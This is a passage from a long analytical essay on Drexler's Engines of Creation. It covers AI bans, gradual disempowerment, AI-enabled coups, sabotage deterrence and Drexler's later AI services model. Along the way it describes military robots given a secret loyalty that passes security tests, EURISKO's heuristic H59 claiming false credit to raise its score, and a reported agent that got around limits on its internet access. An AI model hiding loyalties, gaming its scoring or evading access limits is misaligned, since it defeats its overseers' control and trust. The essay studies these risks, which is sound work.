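A worldwide ban would avoid that problem if governments could agree on its terms and check that everyone obeyed. Nuclear weapons require rare isotopes, so negotiators can define what they are banning. But biochemistry leads to nanotechnology, and ordinary computing leads to AI, in small steps that each bring medical, military or economic benefits, so Drexler sees no natural place to stop. Inspectors would also have to look for microscopic replicators and intangible software, and he asks how they could rule out a hacker in a basement.

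The remaining option is to stop the technology by force, which would require one power to conquer its nuclear-armed rivals, watch the whole world indefinitely, and never use the forbidden technology itself. Drexler writes in chapter 11 that only "universal policing on a totalitarian scale" could stop independent development for good. If the police ever missed something, the threat would emerge in a world that had also banned open work on active shields.

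This argument is strong against a permanent ban but weaker against a local one, because Drexler assumes that rivals would carry on at the same speed after the leader stopped. Followers often learn from the leader's publications, hire its former staff and buy its equipment, so a pause in the leading country could slow them too. The country would lose less of its lead if its rivals' progress depended heavily on its own work.

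Drexler also gives little attention to a ban that lasts ten years and then collapses. By his standard such a ban would have failed, but it could still be worth having if people used the time well. He comes close to admitting this when he writes that "selective, intelligently targeted delay" will be necessary to postpone threats until people are ready for them.

### States that no longer need people

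A failed ban frightens Drexler because a hostile state could win the race. In the past, a country could fall several years behind in technology and still keep a rough military balance, but he says that with fast replicators or advanced AI, falling a single day behind could be fatal.

It is doubtful that a one-day lead in replicators would be decisive. A day holds about 86 copying periods of 1,000 seconds, enough in theory to turn one replicator into more than a million tons of them. But heat and shortages of material would slow that growth, and a rival one day behind would soon reach the same limits, so the lead would be decisive only if the leader attacked at once. A decisive one-day lead is more plausible with AI. At a millionfold speed-up, automated engineers would do about 2,700 years of thinking in a day, though they would have little time to test the results.

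The same technology could threaten a state's own people. Rulers have always needed subjects to grow food, make weapons, fight and collect taxes, so even a cruel government has a reason to keep most of its subjects alive, and those subjects have some power to refuse orders. In chapter 13, Drexler warns that totalitarian states whose technology needed neither workers nor soldiers "might well discard most of the population".

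A government could stop needing people without wanting to get rid of them. Governments already support retired people who neither work nor fight, partly because they vote and partly because most people think it would be wrong to abandon them. It's unclear whether elections and ordinary decency would still restrain a government that could safely ignore both.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that these restraints would weaken even without a tyrant. People influence economies and governments explicitly, through choices such as how to vote and what to buy, and implicitly, because neither can function without human work. In the United States, about 60% of national income pays for labour, and consumer spending equals about 70% of national income. If AI replaced most workers, most income would no longer go to them, so they would have less influence as consumers.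 A government funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to represent its citizens.

Each step could look sensible at the time. A company that insisted on human managers would lose business to one that didn't, and the winner could spend some of its profits lobbying for rules that favoured more automation. In the milder outcome Kulveit and colleagues describe, people live comfortably while their share of influence shrinks. In the worse one, machines make more profitable use of land and energy, and people can no longer afford the necessities of life. Drexler's totalitarian state chooses to discard its population, but here nobody has to make that choice, so removing a dictator would not solve the problem.

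Oil-rich states offer a partial test, since some of them already need few taxpayers. Several are autocracies that give their citizens generous benefits and little power. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is, so good institutions can evidently outlast a government's dependence on taxpayers. Unlike a fully automated state, though, Norway still needs people to serve as soldiers, police and civil servants.

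*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) argues that accounts of this kind also assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people gradually lose influence. It suggests that mass unemployment might instead bring down governments or provoke a ban while voters still had the power to impose one. Kulveit and colleagues had already argued that AI could make it harder for people to organise, because it would give states much more influence over culture and behaviour. Past experience cannot settle the disagreement, since no society has yet run without human labour.

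A sudden seizure of power is closer to what Drexler feared. *AI-enabled coups*, a report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) for Forethought, considers how one person or a small group could take over a country, including an established democracy. According to the report's summary, even dictators rely on other people to keep them in power. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can leak a plan or carry it out badly.

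Davidson and colleagues describe several ways AI could remove this obstacle. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with machines that obey only him. The leader of an AI project could build a secret loyalty into military robots, so that they passed their security tests but still obeyed him when he tried to seize power. Or a few senior people could keep the best systems for themselves and use them to develop weapons, plan strategy and break into computers. Davidson and colleagues think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of advanced AI projects, and Drexler's leading force would include many such people.

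### A leading force under democratic control

Drexler believed in 1986 that the democracies together were already the leading force, because they led in software and biotechnology. He wanted them to stay far enough ahead to work carefully, since people who think they are losing a race may panic. Democratic governments already had the weapons to destroy continents and the power to imprison or kill their own citizens. But he thought elections, courts and a free press had kept them fairly tame, and he worried more about their laziness and incompetence than their wickedness.

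That record is reassuring, but it comes from governments that had to rely on many people. A court order against a president has force because officials and soldiers obey the court. If machines did those jobs, somebody would have to design them to obey the court too, and the coup report shows why a president might not want them to.

Davidson and colleagues recommend enforced rules against misuse, audits for secret loyalties, and government purchases from several independent suppliers. They also want AI projects to share their best systems with multiple parties. Sharing makes a coup harder, but it also makes theft easier. If ten organisations each had an independent 2% chance of losing a copy in a given year, the chance that at least one would lose it would be about 18%. A stolen copy could end the lead that Drexler's plan depends on.

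Drexler proposed protecting the lead by hiding how the first assemblers were made. Once these crude assemblers worked, the protein machines that built them would be obsolete. The leading force could then destroy the machines' designs without slowing its own progress, and anyone starting later would have to find the route again. Drexler also suggested dividing the work so that few people ever knew more than a small part of it. He expected most scientists to have little reason to repeat the work if they already had sealed laboratories and limited assemblers.

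Drexler acknowledged that the secret would not last. Rivals who heard that assemblers worked would know that the search was worth paying for. He had also published the general route in 1981 and described it again in chapter 1, so only the detailed designs would be left to hide. Secrecy also fits awkwardly with his demand for public scrutiny, because outsiders can't examine records that no longer exist.

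The idea doesn't work well for AI. Even if a company keeps its training methods secret, a thief who copies the finished model's files can use the model without knowing those methods. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) therefore focus much of their effort on how to protect the files.

### Cooperation with the other side

Drexler thought an all-out secret programme could not stay secret, because too many people would have to work on it for too long. It would also frighten the Soviet Union, whose leaders might attack while they still had the chance. He therefore considered developing the technology jointly with the Soviets and sharing everything.

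Drexler thought cooperation was more practical than it sounded. Arms negotiators try to restrict each other and argue about the meaning of words, while engineers on a joint project want the same result and can discuss it in mathematics and diagrams. Even an arms treaty on nanotechnology would require close cooperation, because each side's experts would have to be constantly in the other's laboratories to check compliance. The United States and the Soviet Union had flown a joint space mission in the 1970s, but this is modest evidence because the linked spacecraft could not have helped either country conquer the other.

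Drexler rejected full sharing because he thought equal strength would not bring safety. If two gunmen face each other with weapons drawn, their power is balanced, but whoever shoots first wins. He settled on a compromise in which the democracies would keep their lead, threaten no government's control of its own territory, run their institutions as openly as they could, and offer the Soviets a part in the work. If the Soviets refused, the offer might still reassure them a little.

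It might not reassure them much, because they would have to trust a rival with overwhelming power not to change its mind. Drexler hoped that institutions with great "built-in inertia" would help. In a paper hosted by the Foresight Institute, Mark Gubrud argues instead that assemblers will eventually require an integrated international security system, and that relying on unilateral "peace through strength" leads toward the next world war. He admits that arms control and collective security would need unprecedented restraint and could collapse if countries kept threatening one another.

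The democracies might not stay united either. *Policy and Prospects*, a chapter from a later book Drexler co-wrote, includes a scenario in which Japan leads, Europe follows with growing hostility and the United States joins the race late. All three start military programmes, some of them secret, and the strategists who play out the resulting wars "come away shaken".

### Inspecting a device without learning how to build it

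Drexler needed a way for rivals to check each other's defences without handing over the technology. His example was an automated system in space that would fire only at a mass launch of missiles, whichever side launched them. In the endnotes, he distinguishes four levels of knowledge about a device. The table illustrates them with an interceptor from such a system and an AI data centre, which he did not discuss.

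| What the inspector knows | Interceptor | AI data centre |
|---|---|---|
| What it cannot do | It cannot hit a target on the ground | It cannot train a model above an agreed size |
| What it can do | It can hit a rising missile | It can answer customers' questions |
| What it is | Its parts and how they fit together | Its chips, connections and software |
| How to make it | The manufacturing process | How to make the chips and train the models |

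Drexler writes that "know-what isn't the same as know-how", meaning that an inspector can often learn something at one level without learning everything at the next. Rivals mainly want to know that a defence can't be used as a weapon and that it works. They may need to see some of the design to be sure, but they don't need to know how to manufacture it.

Inspection works best for machines with fixed abilities. An inspector can measure an interceptor's fuel and work out that it could never reach the ground. But a computer or an assembler follows its program, which the owner can change after the inspector leaves. Chips used to answer customers' questions today may be used to train a new model tomorrow. Inspectors would therefore need continuous access to the software, which contains most of the secrets.

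### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks (an AI safety researcher), Schmidt (a former head of Google) and Wang (the founder of the data company Scale AI) expect that if a country tries to gain a monopoly on superintelligence, its rivals will sabotage the project, as Drexler feared the Soviets might do. The rivals would be in danger whether the country controlled the machine or lost control of it. The three call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and they want to make the threat of sabotage explicit.

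The attacks could begin with spying and with hackers quietly spoiling a training run, then escalate to open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, and finally to missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues think a government could do little to protect itself. An underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

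Drexler rejected a balance of power because a short lead could be decisive. In a scheme based on sabotage, rivals keep the balance by disabling any project that would upset it. Nuclear deterrence works because an attacker expects terrible retaliation, but a hacker who ruins a training run may never be identified. This makes the threat of sabotage more believable, but it also makes countries more likely to carry it out, perhaps against a harmless project. The attackers would also have to judge from outside how close a project was to success. If AI systems were improving their own software, the danger could grow quickly without any visible change to the building.

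To reduce mistakes, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors examine the code and commands at a site and report only whether it complies with the agreed limits. A rival would gain knowledge at Drexler's first level and almost nothing beyond it. But both countries would have to trust the inspectors, and each would suspect the other of tampering with them.

### Do large computing sites make a halt possible?

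Drexler's hacker in a basement could not train one of today's leading AI models. Training takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make, in data centres that use enormous amounts of electricity. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the chips to enriched uranium. They say satellites can easily detect undeclared data centres, and they propose licences to track each chip, cameras that reveal tampering, and chips that shut down if somebody moves them to the wrong country.

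This answers a good part of Drexler's objection. Negotiators could limit the number of chips or the amount of computing. The limit would be somewhat arbitrary but measurable, like a speed limit, and inspectors would know where to look. The governments that control the supply of chips could also slow countries that refused to sign, so a halt could begin before every country agreed.

Hendrycks and colleagues nevertheless dismiss a voluntary moratorium. They say that armed forces want the abilities that would trigger it, and that a treaty without verification would be ineffective. The second objection is hard to reconcile with their own plan. If spies and satellites can find a project well enough to sabotage it, they can also help to enforce a treaty, and the cost of hiding a data centre underground would also discourage cheating. Their better argument is that countries will break a treaty unless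 they fear the consequences, but that is a reason to add penalties to a treaty rather than give up on one.

Proposals for a halt differ in how much they demand. Buterin's would cut the world's computing power for a year or two in an emergency. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, call for an international ban and suggest making it illegal to own more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without monitoring. Satellites could not detect so few chips, so enforcing the limit would depend on tracking chips from the factory and finding the millions already sold. This comes much closer to the intrusive policing that Drexler warned about.

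Yudkowsky and Soares set the limit so low because AI methods keep getting more efficient. If the number of chips needed for a dangerous system halved every year, a project that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 100 in ten years. To prevent that, governments would have to restrict research on better methods, and such research is as hard to detect now as it was in 1986. The limit also leaves a gap for existing models, which people can copy and run on far fewer chips than it took to train them.

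The calls made in 2026 were for less than a halt. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace and seeking global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match that. This limited commitment is roughly what Drexler would have predicted, because a company can admit evaluators without falling behind its competitors but can't coordinate the industry's pace by itself.

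OpenAI also said that month that it was pausing training of its most capable models, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. So a leading company can pause without waiting for the others, at least when its own systems have alarmed it. One company's pause is far short of a worldwide halt, and President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". But his government and China's also agreed to hold talks on AI, which Drexler would probably have considered the more useful kind of pressure.

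Drexler's "almost impossible" is too pessimistic about detecting violations of an AI treaty that lasts several years, because data centres are visible, though governments would still have to agree to the treaty and keep their word. His argument remains persuasive for a permanent ban, because AI development may not always need large sites. Visible data centres also don't help inspectors find a microscopic replicator, so a government worried about nanotechnology would still face much the same problem he described.

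## Which later writers drew on the book?

Vernor Vinge is the clearest case of a later writer who cited *Engines of Creation* for a claim about AI. Mark Gubrud, Bill Joy and Nick Bostrom cited it for nanotechnology and took their ideas about AI mainly from other people. Many later arguments resemble Drexler's, but this is weak evidence that they drew on his book, because other writers had published similar ideas before 1986 and several of them knew one another. In his letter for the 2006 edition, Drexler credited the book with inspiring a generation of students to make careers in nanotechnology.

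### Moravec

Hans Moravec's two-page review appeared in October 1986. It shows that a leading roboticist read the book in the year it came out, but not that the book changed his mind, and Moravec already had a theory of his own. His *Publications* lists an essay on raw computing power and intelligence from 1975 and an article on intelligent machines in the science-fiction magazine *Analog* from 1979. Moravec (1977), in *Intelligent Machines*, predicted that technology would evolve faster than living things and that computers would surpass human intelligence, which is most of the argument Drexler made nine years later in chapter 11.

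Moravec could hardly have taken the main argument of his best-known book, *Mind Children*, from Drexler. The book came out in October 1988, but *Review of Moravec's Mind Children* (1986), a letter in John McCarthy's computer files, already urges Harvard University Press to publish it. The file is dated 31 December 1986, less than three months after the review appeared. Moravec could still have added material on assemblers to the manuscript at that stage.

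Moravec could also have influenced Drexler. He wrote for *L5 News*, the magazine of a space-settlement society in which Drexler was active, so Drexler may well have come across his ideas before writing *Engines of Creation*.

### Vinge

Vinge drew on the book in his 1993 essay on the technological singularity, the point at which superhuman intelligence makes the future impossible to predict. He praised Drexler's "spectacular insight" into how far technology might go. He cited Drexler's view that superhuman machines were coming and would threaten people's position, but could be confined. Vinge called this Good's ultraintelligent machine "with a dose of caution". He also repeated Drexler's warning that governments might decide they no longer needed citizens.

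In the second use, Vinge cited the book directly for a claim about AI, though he did so to disagree with Drexler about confinement. He also made Drexler sound more definite about timing than he was, writing that Drexler agreed superhuman intelligence would arrive in the near future. Chapter 5 gives no date. Vinge himself said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

Drexler's warning about citizens took on a different meaning when Vinge used it. Drexler had totalitarian states in mind, but Vinge put the warning in a passage about how badly the age after humanity might turn out, next to the possibility of human extinction.

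Vinge did not get the idea of the singularity from Drexler. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he calls a January 1983 piece in *Omni* his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". He also quotes the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's recollection, published in 1958, of a conversation in which John von Neumann spoke of technology approaching "some essential singularity" in human history.

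Two other passages in the essay resemble the book without crediting it. Vinge argues that a law against building such machines would only ensure that somebody else got them first. Drexler makes the same argument against a local ban, but Vinge refers instead to Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*, in which such a law exists. Vinge also says that people outpace natural selection because they can try things out in their heads. Drexler makes the same comparison, which he got from Daniel Dennett. Vinge had read the book and may have remembered both passages, but he could easily have reached either idea without it.

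### Gubrud and "artificial general intelligence"

Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, wrote *Nanotechnology and International Security* for a Foresight Institute conference in 1997. He cites *Engines of Creation* and *Nanosystems* for assemblers, Moravec's *Mind Children* for the growth of computing power, and Vinge for the singularity.

People who have traced the term "artificial general intelligence" usually credit this paper with its earliest known use. Gubrud defined it there as systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and could replace people in nearly any industrial or military job that needs intelligence. He added that they need not be conscious or work like a brain. Nobody seems to have found an earlier use of the term, though one could still turn up.

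The term caught on after about 2002, when the AI researcher Shane Legg suggested it to his colleague Ben Goertzel as a book title, apparently without knowing that Gubrud had used it. Its later popularity therefore didn't come from Gubrud's paper and shouldn't be counted as part of Drexler's influence, even though the phrase first appeared at a conference run by the institute he had co-founded.

The argument is the stronger link. Gubrud, who was worried about arms races, explained why replicators would make them unstable. Each generation of copying doubles a country's stock of factories, so a country that starts one generation late has half as many. He gave fifteen minutes as a possible generation time, which would leave a country that started an hour late with one-sixteenth as many factories as its rival until shortages of material slowed the rival down. His calculation puts numbers to Drexler's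 claim that a single day's delay could be fatal.

Gubrud then argued that advanced AI could cause the same trouble even if assemblers never worked, since a fully automated industry can build more of itself. He thought it would be safer for assemblers to come first, because people would have time to get used to self-replicating industry before AI sped everything up. If AI came first, the step from the first assembler to full deployment might be too quick to control.

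Some of Gubrud's other points may also come from the book. He writes that electronic signals travel a million times faster than nerve signals, which is Drexler's ratio, but anybody can look up the two speeds. He also fears that undemocratic states might exterminate "surplus" populations. Drexler had warned about unwanted citizens, but Vinge had already repeated the warning, so Gubrud could have picked it up from either of them.

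### Joy and his critics

Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, brought chapter 11 to a much larger audience with his essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", published in *Wired* in April 2000. The essay warned about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. *The Future Doesn't Need Us*, a post to a mailing list for Extropians (enthusiasts for using technology to transcend human limits), pointed out that Joy discussed the "Engines of Destruction" chapter and gray goo, and that much of what he wrote paralleled Drexler. Joy relied on Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil for his discussion of robots, although the chapter covered that threat too.

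Joy took a danger he warned about from the book, but he came to the opposite conclusion about policy. Drexler thought that nobody could safely stop developing the technology and that the democracies should build active shields. Joy thought that a shield might attack the biosphere it was meant to protect and that people should give up the most dangerous research.

Brown and Duguid (2001), in *Don't Count Society Out*, replied that Joy had extrapolated from technology and ignored the society around it. They mention *Engines of Creation* once, as an early book that raised both the benefits and the dangers of nanotechnology. Their best examples are failed predictions about nuclear power. In 1940 a physicist promised cars that would run on a uranium plant the size of a typewriter. In 1974 experts expected some 4,000 American nuclear power stations by the end of the century, but only about 100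 were running when Brown and Duguid wrote. Genetically modified food had looked equally unstoppable in the late 1990s, until protests, boycotts and regulators hindered it.

These examples count against Drexler's belief in inevitability as well as Joy's. They are less convincing for technology that armies want. The countries that lost interest in nuclear cars still built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons, and Drexler's argument about races was mainly about that kind of technology.

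Brown and Duguid were right that a replicator depends on its surroundings, and they quoted Ralph Merkle's point that artificial replicators work only in carefully controlled conditions. Their confidence about AI has not held up well. They wrote that computer science was almost as far as ever from a machine with the language, learning and common sense of a five-year-old. Language models have since removed that reassurance, at least for language. They also took comfort from a conference in 2000 where experts had rated the chance of robots displacing people at zero on a scale of zero to five, but that rating was only a poll of opinion.

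Another of Joy's critics had argued with Drexler directly. *Why the future needs Bill Joy* recalls how its writer took a job in AI, learned enough to challenge the book's AI projections, and got Drexler to back down "a little". This is one person's memory, but it is rare evidence that somebody in the field read those projections closely enough to dispute them with Drexler.

### Yudkowsky and Bostrom

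Eliezer Yudkowsky has said he found the idea of the singularity as a teenager, in Vinge's story collection *True Names and Other Dangers*. His essay *Staring into the Singularity* (1996) starts from computers that double in speed every two years. Once AI systems running on those computers do the research, the next doubling takes two years, the one after that takes one year, then six months, and so on, and the infinite series adds up to four years.

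Yudkowsky's 1996 argument is closer to Drexler's loop of faster computers than to Good's loop of better designers, but that isn't good evidence that he borrowed it from Drexler. The doubling of computer speeds was common knowledge by then, and Yudkowsky only had to ask what would happen when computers started doing the research themselves.

In *Raised in Technophilia*, a 2008 post, he recalled that his childhood faith in technology first cracked in 1997 or 1998, when he noticed fellow enthusiasts saying foolish things about how easy molecular nanotechnology would be to manage. They were arguing about whether attack would be easier than defence, a question Drexler had made central to chapter 11. So the book probably indirectly helped turn him from an enthusiast into someone who worried about dangerous technology. I give this more weight than any similarity between his and Drexler's arguments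 about AI.

Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) cites *Engines of Creation* for the idea of bacterium-sized robots that could eat the biosphere. Bostrom put deliberate misuse of nanotechnology at the top of his list and accidents further down, two years before Drexler publicly made the same shift in emphasis from accidents to misuse. Badly programmed superintelligence is a separate entry. The list looks a little like chapter 11 because it includes both nanotechnology and superintelligence, but it also covers nuclear war, asteroids and the possibility that we live in a simulation that could be shut down.

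Other writers' influence on Bostrom's thinking about AI is easier to document than Drexler's. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom quotes Good's passage on the intelligence explosion. Moravec records that Bostrom invited his 1998 paper on when computers would match the human brain. Bostrom certainly knew Drexler's book, but he did not need it to reach his conclusions about machine intelligence.

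### Freitas and Merkle

Freitas and Merkle drew on Minsky rather than Drexler in their 2004 section on replicators and AI, even though they shared Drexler's interest in assemblers and credited his work on safeguards.

They asked whether AI or replicators would come first. They estimated that a computer equal to a human brain would need 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ operations per second, while a tiny robot that repaired cells would need at most 10⁹. Replicators also need much less stored information than a mind does. They concluded that people would probably build versatile replicators long before AI, and that the first replicators would have no AI on board.

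So far, the opposite has happened. AI systems hold conversations and write software, and nobody has built a molecular replicator of the kind they had in mind. They compared how much computing each machine would need, but computing became cheap and placing molecules precisely did not.

Freitas and Merkle also give an example of how unreliable a trail of citations can be. In the 1970s Carl Sagan quoted Minsky as claiming that a million bits, correctly arranged, might be enough for a true intellect. Minsky told them that he did not recall saying exactly that. He thought the source was a passage he wrote in 1968, suggesting that a million *elements of knowledge* might be enough for a very great intelligence. If each element takes a few hundred bits, Sagan's figure was too low by a factor of several hundred.

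The table sorts the links by how directly each writer used the book.

| Evidence | Examples |
|---|---|
| Cites the book for a claim about AI | Vinge on confining superhuman machines |
| Cites the book only for nanotechnology | Gubrud on assemblers, Joy on gray goo, Brown and Duguid on benefits and dangers, Bostrom on replicators, Freitas and Merkle on safeguards |
| Resembles the book without crediting it | Vinge on bans, Gubrud on surplus populations, Yudkowsky on ever faster computers |

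### Older sources for the same ideas

Good's work is the strongest reason to doubt any claim that Drexler shaped later thinking about runaway AI. Good published the argument about twenty years before Drexler, who gave it only a sentence, and Vinge and Bostrom both quote Good. Good had even raised the problem of control, adding the condition that the machine be "docile enough" to tell people how to control it.

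Moravec published before Drexler on the possibility that machines might succeed people, and he stayed in close contact with the other writers. This weakens the claim that later writers learned the idea from Drexler. The NASA conference volume that contains Vinge's essay also includes a paper by Moravec.

Minsky's influence is harder to separate from Drexler's, because the book borrows Minsky's picture of the mind as a society. Later writers who use that picture may have got it from either man. Vinge, who uses it to describe a superhuman mind, cites Minsky.

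Academic references understate the importance of science fiction. Minsky, in his foreword to Drexler's book, credited its writers with the most successful forecasts, and Vinge thought they were perhaps the first to feel that the future had become unknowable. In Greg Bear's 1983 story "Blood Music", a biologist's engineered cells become intelligent, multiply and remake the world. Vinge cites it for how quickly such a change might happen. Bear combined intelligence with runaway replication three years before Drexler's book, though his replicators, unlike Drexler's, were themselves intelligent.

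None of these older sources describes Drexler's assembler, so when a later writer on AI mentions assemblers or gray goo, the idea almost certainly came from *Engines of Creation*, even if second-hand.

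## How did Drexler's own view of AI change?

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler feared that AI systems might out-think whole societies and displace people. By 2019 he expected AI to develop as a growing collection of services, each doing a limited job. He no longer thought a single machine with its own goals was the most likely route to superintelligence, or even a very useful product.

Chapter 11 describes an early form of this idea, the Agora proposal, for a design system made of many simple programs that would sell their services to one another. The programs would run on many machines, so no group could easily seize the whole system. This addressed a weakness in Drexler's plan for the leading force, which would lose its lead if someone stole its automated engineers. He then developed the idea with Mark Miller, a computer scientist at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, in three papers published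 in 1988.

### How a market of programs would work

The main paper, *Markets and Computation* (Miller and Drexler, 1988), deals with sharing computers among programs that serve different people. A simple scheduler gives every running process an equal turn. If ten programs run one process each, each gets a tenth of the time. If one program then starts ten more copies of itself, it has eleven of the twenty processes and gets 55% of the time, leaving 5% for each of the others.

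Miller and Drexler proposed that programs pay machine owners for processor time and storage. Each program would pass its costs on to the person or program using it, perhaps with a royalty for its author. If an engineer wanted a lighter bracket, a design program might buy a stress calculation from another program, then bill the engineer for the whole job. It should take the job only if the engineer would pay more than it cost. When many customers wanted stress calculations, the price would rise and less valuable jobs would wait, without anyone having to rank them all.

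No program could read or alter another's code, so customers could use a valuable program without being able to copy it. In one example, the customer's machine displays and edits a design while programs elsewhere test it and suggest changes. Miller and Drexler compared stealing such a system to stealing a railway rather than a car.

A companion paper, *Incentive Engineering*, explains how to sell processor time. An ordinary auction fails because a program has to be running to raise its bid, and it can't run until it has won. Miller and Drexler therefore made bids rise automatically, at different rates. If one program bids 5 units and its bid rises by 1 a second, while another starts at 0 and rises by 2, the second catches up after five seconds. The highest bidder runs next but pays only the second-highest bid, so it has little reason to guess what the others will offer. Programs also rent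 storage space, and lose it if they can't pay.

Waldspurger, Hogg and colleagues (1992) soon built Spawn, a working market that allocated idle computer time on a network of workstations. They tested it mainly on simulations that repeat many random trials, which are easy to divide. This made Spawn a good test of allocating computer time, but not of whether a market of programs could design anything.

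### A cure for false credit

In *Comparative Ecology*, Miller and Drexler (1988) applied their market to EURISKO, whose heuristic H59 had raised its own score by claiming credit for other heuristics' discoveries. Lenat had protected some of the judging rules from change. Miller and Drexler pointed out that this would work fully only if he protected every rule that awarded scores, which would stop the program from improving its own judgement. Forbidding rules from rewarding themselves wouldn't be enough either, because two rules could reward each other.

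Their remedy was a currency that the heuristics could not create. If two heuristics pay each other ten units for worthless praise, neither gains and both still pay for computing time, so they run out of money unless somebody outside the pair pays them. The money would ultimately come from people buying useful results.

This would have stopped H59, but it leaves customers to judge what is useful. A program that exploited an error in an aircraft simulator could earn good money until somebody built the aircraft and revealed the error. Miller and Drexler admitted that fraud would remain a problem, because an official referee would have to understand every promise that programs made to one another. They hoped that reputation services would discourage fraud by posing as ordinary customers to test programs.

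### Intelligence without a will

Miller and Drexler also argued that a system can be intelligent without having goals of its own. They wrote that human society may be the most intelligent system known, since no individual could match the achievements of even the computer industry. Yet people have different goals, and society as a whole typically has none. They argued that a large market of programs could be intelligent in the same way.

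The comparison with society is only partly reassuring, because a society can ruin a fishery that none of its members wanted to ruin. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes how ordinary competition could similarly push people aside, even if no machine aimed to. But a system cleverer than any person need not have a goal of its own, and chapter 11 had left unexplained why it would.

### The services model

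Around 1990, Drexler discussed AI safety with Minsky, who chaired his doctoral committee and told him to write up his ideas. Drexler finally did so at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Bostrom worked across the hall. In a London talk, *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), he called the delay "decades of procrastination". A book-length report with the same title followed in 2019.

Drexler began the talk by observing that AI developers were already using research and development to produce systems that perform tasks. Research and development itself consists of tasks, so AI can take over more and more of it, including the work of creating new AI services. A collection of services that could produce a new service for almost any job would have general ability, even if no single part of it did. He called this Comprehensive AI Services. In his slides for a 2019 workshop, *The Comprehensive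 AI Services framework*, he described the model as "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive", so he was also recommending that people build AI this way.

In Drexler's usage, a service does a job in limited time with limited resources. One of his examples is a translation system that draws on more knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology than any human translator has. It turns text in one language into text in another, and it makes no plans to change the world. Some services would be agents, such as a self-driving car that has to plan and make decisions, but the car's job ends when it reaches its destination.

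The services model also revises Good's idea of an intelligence explosion, in which a machine designs a better machine. In Drexler's version, developers keep adding better tools to a shared stock and use them to make the next ones, with less human work each time. He pointed to AI systems that already designed some neural networks better than people could. Those systems had no aim of improving themselves, and researchers used the designs they produced.

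For safety, Drexler relied on limiting AI systems' tasks and separating their roles. One system could propose plans, another could predict what people would think of the results, and people would choose among the options. In the genie machine example, the second system could predict that the owners of the riverbank houses would object to losing them. Drexler recalled a remark by Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, that the usual disaster stories assume superintelligence without common sense.

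*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) also used one of Bostrom's theses to limit another. If great intelligence can go with almost any goal, it can go with a small one, such as translating a page by noon, which gives a machine much less reason to seize resources. But Bostrom's paperclip example showed that a small goal isn't enough by itself, so the limits on time and resources have to hold even when exceeding them would help with the task.

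In the report, Drexler warned that services could help bad actors, produce addictive products and make it easier to build dangerous agents. In the talk, he said his main worry for the next ten or twenty years was instability, including AI propaganda and an arms race that ended in war.

### What he kept and what he dropped

Drexler still believed that technical AI doesn't need a humanlike mind, and he still wanted separate systems to check one another. But the copied brain, his main example of a fast mind in 1986, is not central to the services model. He also became much less worried that machines would take over on their own initiative.

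In the talk, he argued on practical grounds that an AI system trying to take over the world would have to overthrow the Chinese government, probably at the first attempt, without knowing what surveillance or AI China had. An intelligent system would see that this was a bad plan. This is a good reason to doubt that an AI would attack early and openly, but it applies less well to a system that waits for a better opportunity, or one that gains power gradually because people keep giving it more work.

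In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (Ngo, 2019), the AI researcher Richard Ngo compared Drexler's shift from self-improving superintelligence to AI services with his shift in nanotechnology from self-replicating machines to controlled manufacturing. Both times, Drexler found a way to get the benefits without building the dangerous technology, though this does not prevent somebody else from building it.

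### Would agents win anyway?

Ngo agreed that AI services would probably replace people in most intellectually demanding jobs before anyone built a single superhuman machine, but he doubted that services would remain the best way to organise AI. He argued that a very powerful service is hard to make safe, and that weak services are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

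He used writing his own critique as an example of a task that is hard to divide. He had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it constantly, and he couldn't see how separate services would share that work. Systems that learned a whole task were also beating systems in which people had designed the parts. And any program that coordinated the services would need broad knowledge and the ability to carry out long plans, which might make it the sort of agent Drexler wanted to avoid.

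Drexler had answered a similar question in 2018, when he doubted that training one system on everything, with one objective, was a coherent idea. He asked what reward would cover organic chemistry, ancient Greek and tennis-playing robots.

Language models soon gave a partial answer. A model that learns to predict text picks up both chemistry and Greek, but not physical skills such as tennis. Drexler later acknowledged that these models were far from anything he had anticipated, but he thought his general picture still fitted. He had some reason to think so, because a model trained only to predict text, much like his translator, has wide knowledge and no evident lasting goal. Developers have since trained such models further to act as agents, largely because customers want them to do work as well as answer questions.

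The writer Gwern Branwen had predicted that kind of pressure in a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Branwen argued that an AI that only gives advice will lose business to one that acts for itself, because the first has to wait for a person to act on its advice. Branwen added that agents can also learn better, because they can choose which data to gather and which calculations to run.

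Drexler partly answered this in his talk. He accepted that agents were useful and that a battlefield system might have to act at machine speed. But he expected leaders to keep the larger decisions, since they don't want to give up power and strategy usually unfolds slowly enough for them to choose. This is plausible for a government deciding whether to go to war, but less so for a company whose rivals act within seconds. Somebody who only wants to make money may also be happy to let an agent decide.

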